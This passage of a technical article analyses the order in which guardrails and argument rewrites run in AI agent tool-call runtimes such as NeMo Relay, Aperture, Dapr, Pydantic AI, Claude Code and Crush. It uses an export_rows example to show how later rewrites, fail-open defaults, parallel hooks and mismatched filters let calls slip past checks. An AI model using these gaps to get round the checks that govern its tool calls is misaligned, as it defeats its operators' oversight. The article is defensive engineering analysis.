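An administrator can also limit a validating webhook to objects with a particular label, but Kubernetes advises against this for compulsory checks because users could avoid the webhook by choosing their own labels. The API server checks the label on the object it would send to the webhook, so when a user creates an object, a mutating webhook that changes the label can also cause the server to skip the validating webhook. Filters on the type of object have a safer default. If a request modifies the same resource through a different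 version of the API, the server still calls the webhook and converts the object to a version the webhook accepts.

Kubernetes also keeps an audit log of its mutating webhooks. At the basic level, the log records which webhook ran, in which round, and whether it changed the object. A more detailed level can record the change itself. With such a log for `export_rows`, an investigator could find the step that set the limit to 5,000.

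### PostgreSQL: checking the proposed row

PostgreSQL can restrict which rows of a table each user may read or write. An administrator writes a policy with up to two conditions, `USING` for existing rows and `WITH CHECK` for new or updated ones. The database can also run *triggers*, which Crunchy Data's *Overview of Trigger Behavior* defines as instructions to run a function automatically whenever a certain type of operation takes place. A `BEFORE` trigger that runs for each row can change the row before PostgreSQL stores it.

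According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE POLICY*, when a user inserts or updates a row, the database runs the `BEFORE` triggers, applies the `WITH CHECK` condition to the proposed new contents of the row, tests any other constraints and then changes the data. Arch Linux's *CREATE POLICY*, a copy of a newer manual, gives the same order for `MERGE`, a command that can combine inserts and updates.

The `export_rows` example works correctly under this arrangement. Suppose that users request exports by adding rows to a table called `export_jobs`, which has row-level security turned on and this policy:

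```sql
CREATE POLICY small_exports ON export_jobs
  FOR INSERT
  WITH CHECK (row_limit <= 1000);
```

Suppose the `WITH CHECK` expression in a PostgreSQL row-level security policy caps `row_limit` at 1,000. If a `BEFORE` trigger fills a missing `row_limit` with 5,000, PostgreSQL tests 5,000 and rejects the row. If the trigger cuts large values to 500, a request for 5,000 becomes 500 and passes. Checking after the triggers run avoids wrongly approving the first row and needlessly rejecting the second. If the limit is still missing at that point, comparing it with 1,000 gives null, which the policy treats as a failure, so PostgreSQL rejects the row, whereas the Python guardrail let the missing value pass.

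In an early prototype, *Prototype row-security write trigger*, the PostgreSQL developer Craig Ringer tried implementing row-security policy as a trigger. The biggest problem he found was that any trigger running afterwards could bypass it, and PostgreSQL had no way to force a system trigger to run last. In the finished feature, the database itself applies the policy after all the `BEFORE` triggers have run, so users can't place another trigger between those triggers and the check.

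The check later moved once more. PostgreSQL's developers had built it on an older feature for views, which the SQL standard requires to run after all other constraints. Rasheed and Frost's 2015 change, *Perform RLS WITH CHECK before constraints, etc*, moved the policy check ahead of the constraints. The move was safe because constraints only accept or reject a row. It also changed which error a user receives. In one of the new tests, a user tries to insert a row that both breaks the policy and duplicates an existing key. PostgreSQL now reports the policy violation, so the error does not reveal that the key exists.

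Rasheed and Frost's change also covers two users updating the same row at once. If another user's update makes PostgreSQL compute a new version of the proposed row, PostgreSQL applies the policies and constraints again to that version. It does not rerun the `BEFORE` triggers, because on a table with such triggers it has already locked the correct row by then.

`AFTER` triggers run too late to alter the row in this way because, according to PostgreSQL's manual, all the changes made by the original command are complete when a row-level `AFTER` trigger runs. The trigger can still issue a new update, which PostgreSQL treats as a separate command with its own policy check. PostgreSQL skips this check if the trigger's function runs with the rights of a user who is exempt from the policies, such as a superuser.

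### What counts as final

The three systems apply their checks to different values, and each leaves different opportunities for later changes.

| System | What the check treats as final | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Linux before 4.8 | The system call as the process made it | A tracer can replace the call |
| Linux 4.8 and later | The system call after the tracer has finished | The kernel can shorten arguments, and the process can change memory that a pointer refers to |
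| Kubernetes | The object after all mutating code has run | Another request can update the stored object, but it goes through admission again |
| PostgreSQL | The proposed row after the `BEFORE` triggers | An `AFTER` trigger can issue another command, which normally has its own check |

Linux repeats its check because a tracer may intervene after the first one. Kubernetes and PostgreSQL ordinarily need only one check, because they finish the changes before checking and let no other code alter the value between the check and the write. PostgreSQL repeats the check only when a simultaneous update produces a new row.

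All three put the check inside the program that carries out the action, which makes it easier to achieve complete mediation, the security principle that no action should escape the check. Even then, the check can fail if the code that performs the action interprets a value differently, as with the kernel's shortened arguments.

The systems also differ in who can change the rule. A seccomp filter stays in place when a process starts another program, and a process can add filters but not remove existing ones. In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner can create or change its policies. Kubernetes stores admission policies as ordinary objects, so anyone with sufficient permissions can delete them, and a new cluster starts up before its policies exist. Kubernetes 1.36 introduced an experimental feature that loads policies from files on disk before the API server accepts any requests (Kubernetes, 2026).

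## NVIDIA NeMo Relay, where guardrails run before rewrites

NVIDIA's agent toolkit NeMo Relay checks a tool call once and then lets other code rewrite it. NVIDIA documents this order in detail and warns about the consequence in one of its guides. Since 2016, Linux has instead rechecked a system call after a tracer changes it.

NeMo Relay runs registered functions, called *middleware*, around each tool call. It runs all of them only for *managed* calls, in which the application gives Relay the tool's name, its arguments and the function that runs the tool (the *callback*).

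### The stages of a managed call

According to NVIDIA, a managed tool call goes through five stages:

1. Conditional-execution guardrails allow or reject the call.
2. Request intercepts rewrite the arguments.
3. Relay copies the rewritten arguments into a *start event*, a log entry for the beginning of the call.
4. Execution intercepts run around the callback. Each one receives the arguments and a function, usually named `next`, that runs the rest of the chain and finally the tool.
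5. Relay copies the result into an *end event* and returns the real result to the application.

The reference page for the C version of this operation, NVIDIA's *Function nemo_relay_tool_call_execute*, specifies that the guardrails run "on raw args". NVIDIA's *tool.rs* (2026), from the source code of Relay's predecessor, NeMo Flow, shows how this works. One function gives the guardrails a read-only reference to the arguments. If no guardrail blocks the call, the function passes the arguments to the request intercepts and stores the output as `intercepted_args`. The start event and the execution chain both use this stored version, which the guardrails never check.

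One page, NVIDIA's *nemo-relay* overview of the Rust library, lists request intercepts first and conditional guardrails third. This is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with the NeMo Flow code and NVIDIA's guides. But a developer who relied on it would expect guardrails to check the rewritten arguments.

### Why priority numbers can't change the order

Every piece of middleware has a priority number, which sets its order only within its own family, such as the conditional guardrails or the request intercepts. Middleware with lower numbers runs first. Relay runs all the conditional guardrails before any request intercepts, so a guardrail with priority 1,000 still runs before a request intercept with priority 1.

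Registering middleware for a single request doesn't change this either. Relay lets developers attach middleware to a *scope*, a unit of work such as one request or one agent run, and removes it when the scope closes. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, Relay merges these local entries with the global ones and sorts them by priority. A tenant's request intercept can therefore run before a company-wide one, but not before a guardrail.

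The order has been stable. NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide* gives the same sequence for NeMo Flow, and NVIDIA's release notes for Relay 0.11.0 and 1.0.0 list no change to it. Version 1.0.0 does let an application choose which stages run for a particular call, though all of them run by default. NVIDIA's *Module api* lists separate flags for skipping the conditional guardrails, the request intercepts and the execution intercepts. An application can therefore run a call with no guardrails, but it has no setting that moves them after the rewrites.

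### Building `export_rows` in NeMo Relay

A conditional guardrail in Python returns a message to reject a call and `None` to allow it. A request intercept returns the new arguments. The `export_rows` pipeline needs one of each:

```python
import nemo_relay

def cap_rows(tool_name, args):
    if tool_name != "export_rows":
        return None
    limit = args.get("row_limit")
    if limit is not None and limit > 1000:
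        return "row_limit must be 1000 or less"
    return None

def fill_row_limit(tool_name, args):
    if tool_name != "export_rows":
        return args
    return {"row_limit": 5000, **args}

nemo_relay.guardrails.register_tool_conditional_execution(
    "export.cap_rows", 100, cap_rows)
nemo_relay.intercepts.register_tool_request(
    "export.fill_row_limit", 10, False, fill_row_limit)
```

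The intercept has the lower number, 10, but still runs second. If the model requests the `customers` table as a CSV file and omits `row_limit`, the call proceeds as follows.

| Stage | `row_limit` received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `cap_rows` | missing | allows the call |
| `fill_row_limit` | missing | adds 5,000 |
| Start event | 5,000 | Relay queues a log entry |
| `export_rows` | 5,000 | exports 5,000 rows |

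Relay also logs the start and end of each guardrail's run, so the log for this call would contain a completed guardrail check followed by a start event with a `row_limit` of 5,000. Each entry is accurate, and only a reader who knows the rule would see anything wrong with the sequence.

The `False` in the last registration is the value of `break_chain`. If `break_chain` is `True`, Relay skips any later request intercepts. Suppose a developer adds the earlier `cut_limit` step, which reduces large values to 500, as a request intercept with priority 20. With `break_chain` set to `False`, Relay fills in 5,000 and then cuts it to 500. With `True`, the cutting step never runs and the tool receives 5,000. Setting it to `True` would also stop later intercepts for every other tool, because Relay runs `fill_row_limit` for all tools and the function checks the tool's name itself.

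### Rejections and failures

If the model writes a `row_limit` of 5,000 itself, `cap_rows` returns its message and Relay rejects the call without running any request intercept, execution intercept or callback. Relay doesn't record a start or end event for the tool call, but it records a *mark*, a log entry for a single moment. In the NeMo Flow code, the mark has the tool's name and contains the value `rejected: true` and the guardrail's message. The application receives the same message in a `GuardrailRejected` error.

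A team that counts tool calls by their start events will therefore miss every rejected call. The export format also matters, because one of Relay's formats, the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format, omits marks.

A guardrail can also crash. If the model writes the limit as text, `"5000"`, Python can't compare it with the number 1,000 and raises an exception. Relay fails closed, so the tool doesn't run, but the application receives a failure instead of the rejection message about the limit. If the application passes only rejection messages back to the model, the model would get no explanation. In the NeMo Flow code, a crash also ends the call before the line that records the rejection mark.

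A failure in a request or execution intercept also stops the call, but an execution intercept may fail after the tool has finished. NVIDIA points out that the intercept can't undo work it has already started through `next`. If the call fails after the start event, Relay still records an end event, but without a result.

### Sanitize guardrails only change the log

Relay's *sanitize guardrails* clean up only the logged copy of a call. Their name misleadingly suggests that they clean data before the tool receives it. NVIDIA's API reference incorrectly says that a request sanitizer's callback can "inspect and modify tool arguments before the tool executes", but the main middleware guide contradicts this.

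When Relay reaches the start event, it queues a snapshot of the arguments. A separate process within Relay, the dispatcher, later runs the sanitizers on the snapshot and sends the event to the log. The tool doesn't wait for the dispatcher and may already be running by then.

If a developer registered `cut_limit` as a sanitize guardrail by mistake, the log would show an export of 500 rows while the tool exported 5,000. This is worse than having no `cut_limit`, because the log would hide the violation. Relay also handles a sanitizer crash differently. It removes the affected data from the log entry and publishes the rest, while the tool call continues.

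### The preflight helper

Relay provides a function that checks, without running the tool, whether a guardrail would reject a call. It is named `tool_conditional_execution` in Rust and `conditional_execution` in Python. The function runs the guardrails on the arguments it receives and returns their decision. It does not run any request intercepts.

The helper approves an `export_rows` call with no `row_limit`. This correctly predicts Relay's decision, because the managed call will run the same guardrail on the same arguments. But the approval doesn't show whether the final arguments satisfy the rule, and in this case they don't. A test suite built on this helper would pass even though the pipeline exported 5,000 rows.

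NVIDIA's *Function tool_request_intercepts* describes a companion function that runs only the request intercepts and returns the rewritten arguments. If an application passes that output to the preflight helper, `cap_rows` receives 5,000 and rejects it. This check still doesn't cover changes an execution intercept might make. NVIDIA's *nemo_relay.tools*, the Python reference, also mentions only global intercepts, while the Rust page includes those attached to a scope. A service with tenant-specific rewrites should therefore confirm that the Python function runs scoped intercepts too.

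A preflight check can have side effects. Relay logs each guardrail it runs, so a preflight followed by a managed call produces two sets of guardrail entries. A guardrail that deducts from a budget each time it approves a call would deduct twice.

### Using an execution intercept as a last check

Execution intercepts run after all the request intercepts, so one of them can check the rewritten arguments. NVIDIA's *Tool Execution Intercept Outcomes* specifies that each receives the tool's name, the call's identifier and the arguments "entering this intercept". It can stop the tool by raising an exception before it calls `next`:

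```python
async def last_check(context, next_call):
    reason = cap_rows(context.tool_name, context.args)
    if reason is not None:
        raise PermissionError(reason)
    result = await next_call(context.args)
    return nemo_relay.ToolExecutionInterceptOutcome(
        result.result, annotation=result.annotation)

nemo_relay.intercepts.register_tool_execution(
    "export.last_check", 1000, last_check)
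```

With this in place, the call without a `row_limit` fails because `last_check` receives 5,000. The code calls `cap_rows` directly because `last_check` can't use the preflight helper to run all the registered guardrails again. NVIDIA forbids middleware callbacks from calling any Relay function that itself runs middleware. The developer therefore has to call each rule by hand and remember to add new ones.

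The check also has to run after every intercept that changes the arguments. Execution intercepts are nested, with the lowest priority number on the outside, and each can change the arguments before passing them inward through `next`. `last_check` catches an increase to `row_limit` made by an intercept with priority 10, but an intercept with priority 2,000 runs after the check and can raise the limit without another test. The registration function has no option to reserve the last place, so another developer or a plugin can always choose a higher number.

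An outer intercept can also skip the check by never calling `next`, which NVIDIA's *Wrap Execution* describes as a valid way to replace the rest of the call. If the intercept returns a stored result, the tool doesn't run and there is little to check. But if it sends the export to another service, rows leave the database without `last_check` running. Retries are less of a problem, because each call to `next` sends the arguments through the inner check again.

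NVIDIA considers conditional guardrails clearer for ordinary decisions to allow or block a call, and recommends execution intercepts that skip `next` for replacing the entire result. Relay logs a refusal by `last_check` as a start and an end without a result, instead of a rejection mark, because the refusal comes after the start event. The arguments in the start event can also differ from the final ones, because Relay copies them before any execution intercept runs.

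Even with these limitations, `last_check` would stop the missing-limit call, which the guardrail alone does not stop. A team can rely on `last_check` only if it controls every execution intercept in the application.

### The same order in a coding agent

Relay can also check tool calls for agents that run their own tools. In its guide to one such integration, a proof of concept for the coding agent pi, NVIDIA warns that a request intercept, which runs after the guardrails, can produce a value that a guardrail would have refused. It tells developers to make the decision in the guardrail instead of relying on a later rewrite.

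Here Relay runs as a gateway, a separate program that receives each proposed call from an extension inside pi. If the gateway allows the call, it can send back new arguments for pi to use. The extension accepts them only if they keep the same fields, value types and list lengths.

This restriction happens to stop the main `export_rows` example, because `fill_row_limit` adds a field and the extension blocks the call. But if an intercept applies a tenant setting by changing `row_limit` from 800 to 5,000, the extension accepts the change because the field and its type stay the same. Neither pi nor Relay checks the new value against the tool's permitted range. The extension does record a mark named `tool_arguments_transformed`, so the log shows that the tool ran with different arguments from those proposed.

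An execution intercept can't provide a last check in this arrangement. Relay runs those intercepts around the callback, but pi keeps the callback in its own process, so the gateway never runs them. All pi extensions also share one set of arguments, so an extension that runs after Relay's can change what Relay has approved. NVIDIA lists this among the known issues in version 0.11.0, and its guide calls the check "authoritative over the model, not over the other extensions".

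The pi extension also handles an outage differently from a managed call with a broken guardrail. If it can't reach the gateway, it lets the tool call through by default. To block calls during an outage, an operator has to set `NEMO_RELAY_PI_FAIL` to `closed`.

### The case for checking first

NVIDIA explains what happens at each stage but gives little reason for putting guardrails before request intercepts. It says the order preserves the distinction between intercepts, which change the real call, and sanitize guardrails, which change only the log. That distinction would remain if the conditional guardrails ran after the request intercepts. The practical arguments for checking first are therefore inferences from how Relay behaves.

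The simplest is that checking first can save time. Relay waits for each request intercept to finish before it continues, so an intercept that looks up a customer's settings over the network delays the call. If the guardrail has already rejected the call, Relay skips the lookup. The time saved depends on how often guardrails reject calls and how slow the rewrites are, and it is close to zero for `fill_row_limit`, which adds one number.

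Some rewrites also have side effects that are hard to reverse. An intercept might reserve part of a customer's daily quota or request a temporary password for a database. If the guardrail runs first, a rejected call never reaches these steps, so no other code has to release the quota or cancel the password. The guardrail also never receives the password, which is useful if a different team or an outside company wrote the guardrail.

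Running the guardrail first also lets it check the arguments as the model wrote them, which the earlier rule against a model supplying its own `tenant_id` requires. It makes rejection messages clearer too. If `cap_rows` ran only after the default was added, a model that had left out `row_limit` would get an error that its `row_limit` was too high, and it might not be able to correct a value it never wrote.

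These are good reasons to check before the rewrites, but Relay could also check afterwards and still reject most bad calls early, before any slow or irreversible step. Some guardrails would then run twice on approved calls, and those that count calls or deduct from a budget would need protection against counting the same call twice. For a rule like `cap_rows`, which compares two numbers, the extra work is tiny compared with the harm of an unwanted export of 5,000 customer records.

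## Guardrails in chains and hooks that run in parallel

NeMo Relay runs every conditional guardrail before any request intercept, so a developer can't make a guardrail run after a rewrite. Other runtimes let whoever configures them set the order, or start all checks and rewrites at once. In both designs, a reviewer can find guardrails that miss a rewrite by comparing the arguments each guardrail receives with the arguments the tool receives.

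### Sequential chains

Aperture, a gateway from the networking company Tailscale, sits between AI clients and model providers. Tailscale's *Guardrails* describes a guardrail as a web service that inspects a request or response and returns "allow", "block" or "modify". If the response contains a tool call, "modify" can change the arguments, redirect the call to another tool or remove it.

Aperture calls the guardrails one at a time, highest `preference` number first. Guardrails with the same number run in alphabetical order. Each one receives the version the previous one produced, and a block ends the chain.

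Suppose a team turns the guardrail and the default-filling step for `export_rows` into two Aperture services:

```json
"hooks": {
  "cap-rows":       { "url": "http://cap.example/check", "preference": 20 },
  "fill-row-limit": { "url": "http://fill.example/fill", "preference": 10 }
}
```

If the model leaves out `row_limit`, the result depends on the two numbers.

| `cap-rows` | `fill-row-limit` | Runs first | Outcome |
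|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | `cap-rows` | exports 5,000 rows |
| 10 | 20 | `fill-row-limit` | Aperture blocks the call |
| 10 | 10 | `cap-rows` | exports 5,000 rows |

In the last row, `cap-rows` runs first only because "c" comes before "f". Renaming it `row-cap` would make it run later and prevent the bypass. Copying priority numbers between products is also risky, because Aperture runs the highest number first and NeMo Relay runs the lowest first.

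Only rewrites that run after the check have to keep the arguments within the rule, so running the check last is the simplest way to avoid depending on them.

But the check may not stay last. Suppose the team uses the safe order in the second row, and another team later adds a `tenant-settings` step with a preference of 5. If that step changes a `row_limit` of 800 to 5,000, the export goes ahead, even though nobody has edited `cap-rows`.

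The new step may have nothing to do with security. Tailscale's *Reduce AI token spend without changing your applications* describes tsheadroom, a service that compresses requests to save money. It changes the model's input rather than a tool's arguments, but a guardrail that searches prompts for forbidden text would check either the original or the compressed version, depending on its preference number.

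### Marking the steps that can rewrite

Diagrid sells Catalyst, a managed service based on Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications. Diagrid's *MCP guardrails* explains how to attach a list of hooks to a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The hooks run in list order, and each receives the previous one's output.

Dapr ignores what a hook returns unless the hook's entry in the list has `mutate: true`, so a reviewer can read down the list from a check and find every later step that can change the arguments. Aperture's settings don't show which guardrails can change the arguments, because any guardrail may return "modify".

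Diagrid's sample configuration puts a check called `rbac-check` before a rewrite called `redact-pii`. The check refuses refunds above $1,000, and its code treats a missing `amount` as zero:

```python
if tool == "refund_payment" and args.get("amount", 0) > 1000:
    raise PermissionError("refund exceeds policy limit")
```

This hook order is safe in the sample because `redact-pii` changes only the `email` field, which the check doesn't read. But if a developer added a third hook that filled a missing `amount` with the full price of the purchase, a refund on a $4,000 purchase would pass the check as a refund of zero, just as `export_rows` passes without a `row_limit`.

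The `mutate` setting shows which hooks can rewrite a call, but not which fields they change. Diagrid lets many agents share hooks from a central policy application, and updates to that application take effect without redeploying the agents, so `redact-pii` could start changing `amount` without any change to an agent's configuration. Catalyst records each hook's input and output, so an investigator could trace the change afterwards.

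Few existing agents can use this design as it stands, because applications have to call their tools through Dapr's workflow software, which ordinary MCP clients and agent frameworks don't do. Diagrid recommends simpler access policies for most teams.

### Fixing the order by type

In guards from Grafana, which makes monitoring software, rewrites run before checks. According to Grafana's *Set up guards*, *transforms* replace text that matches a pattern, then *evaluators* judge the content. These guards act on the request to the model, before the model has written any new tool call, but the order matters for the same reason.

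Grafana's example has two guards. The first, with priority 1, redacts US social security numbers, email addresses and phone numbers. The second, with priority 10, uses a language model to judge whether the request is appropriate. This guard checks the same redacted text that the main model will receive.

The rule seems to apply only inside a single guard. Grafana runs separate guards in ascending order of priority, and its example gives the redaction guard priority 1 and the judge priority 10 so that redaction runs first. If a team swapped the priorities, the judge could receive unredacted social security numbers.

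Mozilla.ai's mcpd, which connects agents to their tools, uses the opposite order. *mcpd Plugins* lists seven plugin categories that run in a fixed sequence. Authorisation, rate limiting and validation come before "content", the only category that can change the data. A content plugin that filled in `row_limit` would therefore run after every check, as a request intercept does in NeMo Relay. This order does help reviewers, because every rewrite is in one category.

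### Where to put a redactor

A redactor's position also determines who receives the sensitive text. Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, lets developers list guards for the user's prompt. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the guards run in list order, any replacement prompt passes to the next guard, and a block ends the chain.

If the redactor runs first, later guards receive redacted text, which is useful when one of them sends the prompt to an outside moderation service. However, Pydantic AI saves the redacted version to the message history only if the whole chain finishes. If a later guard blocks the prompt, the original stays in the history, including any password or card number.

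Pydantic suggests putting the redactor last if this matters, and accepts that the earlier guards will then receive the original text. This doesn't help with blocked prompts, though, because under Pydantic's rules, a block by an earlier guard ends the chain before the redactor runs, and the original stays in the history. A team that needs to keep secrets in blocked prompts out of the history would have to clean the history separately.

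Pydantic AI has separate guards for tool calls, which a developer can stack in a list. Each guard receives a read-only copy of the arguments, so it can change them only by explicitly returning a replacement. The message history keeps the model's original arguments even after a replacement. If a guard filled in a `row_limit` of 5,000, the history would show a call with no limit, and anyone investigating the export would need another record to find the real limit.

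### Chains that stop early or skip a step

A guardrail at the end of a chain can be skipped if an earlier hook ends the chain. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems, has three tiers of hooks. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, the chain ends as soon as one hook returns "deny" or "ask". Ending on "deny" is harmless because the tool doesn't run, but after an "ask", a person may approve a call that a later hook would have refused. Microsoft warns administrators not to use a hook in the last tier as a final backstop.

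Systems differ in how they handle a failed step. If a guardrail can't be reached or returns an error, Aperture by default continues as though the guardrail had returned "allow". Grafana's software also lets the request through by default if it can't reach the guard service. Dapr stops a tool call if a hook that runs before the call raises an exception or is missing.

In a chain that fails open, a broken rewrite can be as harmful as a broken check. Suppose `fill-row-limit` is first in the chain but its server is down. `cap-rows` then receives a call with no `row_limit` and allows it, and the tool applies its default. If that default is the entire table, the call runs with no limit. Setting only `cap-rows` to fail closed wouldn't prevent this, because `cap-rows` is working normally. Tailscale's *Set up a guardrail* sets `fail_closed` on a sample service that removes social security numbers,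 a rewrite that has to succeed.

In Aperture, a block stops the whole response, even if the response contains several tool calls. To refuse only one call, a guardrail has to return "modify" and remove that call. Aperture treats this as a rewrite, so the chain continues for the remaining calls. Counting blocks to measure how often `cap-rows` refuses an export would miss these refusals.

### Calls that never enter the chain

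Aperture can also run some tools itself. If an administrator registers an MCP server with Aperture and the model calls one of its tools, Aperture sends the call directly to the server, and Aperture's guardrails don't intercept that outgoing call. They also don't cover requests that go through Aperture's connectors to other web services.

If `export_rows` were on such a server, even a correctly ordered chain would not check the call Aperture sends to it. A guardrail can remove the tool from the list the model receives, but Tailscale recommends access grants for this purpose. Grants control which tools are available. A limit of 1,000 rows would need a check elsewhere, such as on the server that runs the export.

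When the client runs the tool, the arguments can change after Aperture's last guardrail has run. Aperture's guardrails finish before the client receives the response, so they don't check any default or tenant setting that the client then adds.

### Hooks that start together

Pydantic AI can run a slow prompt guard alongside the model to save time. Such a guard can't replace the prompt, because the model has already started with the original. Claude Code and the coding agent Crush also run hooks in parallel, but they let those hooks rewrite a tool call.

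When the model requests a tool, Claude Code starts all the matching hooks together. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains that Claude Code waits for them all to finish before combining their results. If their decisions differ, it applies the strictest, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. One denial therefore stops the call, whichever hook finishes first. ("Defer" ends the turn and keeps the call so that the program running Claude Code can resume it later.)

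A denial doesn't stop the other hooks from running. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs a deletion command while another denies it, and the log entry remains. If the first hook had reserved part of a customer's quota, that part would stay reserved for a call that never ran.

The code that merges hook decisions can contain errors. In November 2026, rulestack reported in *On Claude Code 2.1.319, one hook's defer erased another hook's ask* that a command ran without the prompt one hook had requested. Version 2.1.322 shows the prompt. This is one developer's report, but a team that relies on several hooks can easily run the same kind of test after an update.

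The strictest-decision rule also depends on each hook returning a decision. By default, Claude Code continues with its normal permission rules if a hook crashes or times out. A script that exits with code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix, doesn't block the call either, but code 2 does. The setting `onFailure: "block"` makes a script or web-based hook fail closed.

### Approving one version while a sibling writes another

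Suppose a team using Claude Code has one hook that applies the `cap_rows` rule and another that fills in a missing `row_limit`. The model writes a call without a limit, and both hooks receive that original call. The first doesn't deny it, because there is no limit to check. The second returns new input with a `row_limit` of 5,000. Since neither hook denied the call, Claude Code proceeds with the new limit. Only its permission rules, which it applies to the rewritten input, can still stop the export.

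The team could fix this in a sequential chain by moving the check after the rewrite. Parallel hooks can't be reordered this way because neither receives the other's output, so the check would still run on the original arguments even if the rewrite finished first.

Crush has the same gap, and a hook's approval has a stronger effect there. According to Crush's *Hooks*, every hook receives the raw input from the model. If any hook denies the call, Crush blocks it. If none denies it and at least one returns "allow", Crush runs the tool without asking the user for permission.

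A hook that approves routine work might allow any export with no `row_limit`, on the assumption that the tool's default is small, while a parallel hook sets the limit to 5,000. Crush would apply that approval to the rewritten call and skip the permission prompt. A hook that is only meant to avoid blocking a call should therefore return no decision, which leaves the usual prompt in place.

One of Crush's sample scripts removes secrets from a shell command and returns "allow" together with the new command. The script therefore approves the version it produced. But if another hook also changes the command, the approval may apply to a version that doesn't run.

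### When two hooks rewrite the same call

Rewrites that run in parallel don't behave like the same rewrites run in sequence. The earlier `export_rows` pipeline filled in a missing limit with 5,000, and the next step, which cut large values, reduced it to 500. If the two steps run as parallel hooks, the cutting hook receives a call with no limit and leaves it alone, so the 5,000 supplied by the filling hook is never reduced.

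A different problem arises when both hooks change the same field. Suppose the model's call sets a limit of 800 rows, one hook applies a tenant setting of 5,000, and another cuts the limit to 500. The table compares a sequential chain with the two parallel designs. For Crush, the hook that cuts the limit is last in the configuration file.

| Raw `row_limit` | Hooks | Chain, cutting last | Claude Code | Crush |
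|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | fill and cut | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 800 | tenant setting and cut | 500 | 500 or 5,000 | 500 |

The `cap_rows` rule allows both raw calls, so it prevents none of these results.

Claude Code has two possible results in the second row because it doesn't merge rewrites. Each hook returns a complete replacement for the input, and Claude Code uses one of them. In July 2026, Anthropic documented that the last hook to finish took effect, so the result depended on timing. The current documentation doesn't guarantee which rewrite the tool receives, so a test could pass many times and still fail on a busy machine or after an update. Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input.

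Claude Code also discards any other changes in the version it doesn't use. If the cutting hook also removed a customer's name from the export's title and Claude Code used the tenant hook's version, the name would remain in the title.

Crush makes the result predictable by applying rewrites in the order of the configuration file, however long each hook takes. It treats each rewrite as a patch that replaces only the fields it contains. If two patches change the same field, Crush keeps the later patch's value. Listing the cutting hook last therefore works for the call with 800 rows. It doesn't help with the missing limit, because the order affects only how Crush combines the patches, not what each hook receives.

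Combining patches can also create a call that no hook has produced or checked. Suppose the policy allows up to 5,000 rows in a JSON export but only 1,000 in a CSV export, and the model asks for 800 rows as JSON. One hook raises the limit to 3,000, which the policy allows for JSON. Another changes the format to CSV, which the policy allows for 800 rows. Crush applies both patches, so the tool exports 3,000 rows as CSV and exceeds the 1,000-row limit. Claude Code would have used one hook's complete version, and either version would have satisfied the policy.

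### Filters that decide which hooks run

The runtime first chooses which hooks to start. In Claude Code, the `if` filter compares the model's tool call with a pattern such as `Bash(git *)`, which matches shell commands that begin with `git`. Claude Code checks each command in a line, so the pattern also matches `npm test && git push`. It ignores variable assignments at the start of a command and checks commands nested inside others.

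When Claude Code cannot determine whether a command matches a hook's pattern, it runs the hook. A hook with the narrower pattern `Bash(git push *)` therefore also runs for `echo $(date)`, which has nothing to do with Git. An unnecessary guardrail run takes only a little time, whereas a missed one could let through a forbidden command.

Even a perfect filter can miss a command if a sibling hook rewrites the call after Claude Code checks the filter. Suppose one hook replaces `make release` with the `git push` command it stands for, and a guardrail has the filter `Bash(git push *)`. Claude Code compares the filter with `make release`, finds no match and never starts the guardrail. The other hook then rewrites the call into the command the guardrail was supposed to check. This is one more reason to follow Anthropic's advice to use the permission system for hard limits.

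Filters on a tool's name can fail more simply. An MCP tool's name in Claude Code includes the name of its server, as in `mcp__memory__create_entities`. Claude Code treats the matcher `mcp__memory` as an exact name, so it matches none of the server's tools. Covering them all requires `mcp__memory__.*`. If a plugin supplies the server, the tool's name also includes the plugin's name, so a matcher written for the server alone never starts the hook.

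Claude Code also runs hooks from its settings files for tool calls made by *subagents*, the helper agents to which a main agent delegates work. Crush runs hooks only for the main agent's calls, so a hook could check the request to start a subagent but not an `export_rows` call that the subagent then made.

### Rewriting before the hooks start

A rewrite that finishes before any hook starts is safe in a parallel design, because every hook receives the rewritten arguments. Claude Code's expansion of file paths, described earlier, is an example.

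Anthropic documents this expansion for the `Write`, `Edit` and `Read` tools. A shell command can change the same files, but its hook receives a single string of shell code, in which a path may still be relative. A hook for the file tools alone therefore can't protect a folder from every change. Anthropic suggests also matching the shell tools and using Git to list modified and new files, or scanning the project once at the end of each turn. Both approaches can find changes, but a scan that runs after the command can't prevent them.

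When a user mentions a file with `@` in a prompt, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents without making a tool call, so hooks that run before tool calls can't check them. A permission rule that denies reading the file covers this case.

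## Checking the call again after it has been rewritten

Hooks that run in parallel can't check each other's rewrites, so another check has to examine the call after they finish. In Claude Code, that check can be a fixed permission rule, a model or a person. Anthropic's documentation shows that these checks don't all apply to the same version of the call.

| Check in Claude Code | Version of the call it applies to |
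|---|---|
| Schema validation | Claude's input, before any hook runs |
| Server review in auto mode | Claude's input, before any hook changes it |
| Deny and ask rules | The input after a hook's changes |
| Permission prompt requested by a hook | The hook's new input, if it returns one |

Schema validation comes too early to catch a bad value that a hook writes. The other three need more explanation, because each has exceptions.

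### Fixed rules

A permission rule in Claude Code specifies a tool, often with a pattern for its arguments, and determines whether Claude Code allows a matching call, denies it or asks the user. Claude Code tests these rules against the input a hook returns, so in the earlier `make release` example, a deny rule for `Bash(git push *)` would stop the push that the guardrail's filter missed.

The hook can't override that result. If it returns "allow" with the new command, Claude Code skips the usual permission prompt but still applies deny and ask rules. A draft standard for agent tools, *hooks and input mutation*, recommends the same limit unless a trusted policy explicitly makes the hook's decision final.

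Another type of hook, `PermissionRequest`, runs when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission. It can answer for the user and, if it allows the call, change the input. Claude Code then checks the changed input against the deny and ask rules again, so the hook can't turn a harmless command into a forbidden one unchecked.

A `PermissionRequest` hook is a poor place for a guardrail that has to cover every call, because it doesn't run for calls that need no permission. An existing script that relies on exit code 2 to block calls also won't block them there, because the hook has to return an explicit decision to deny.

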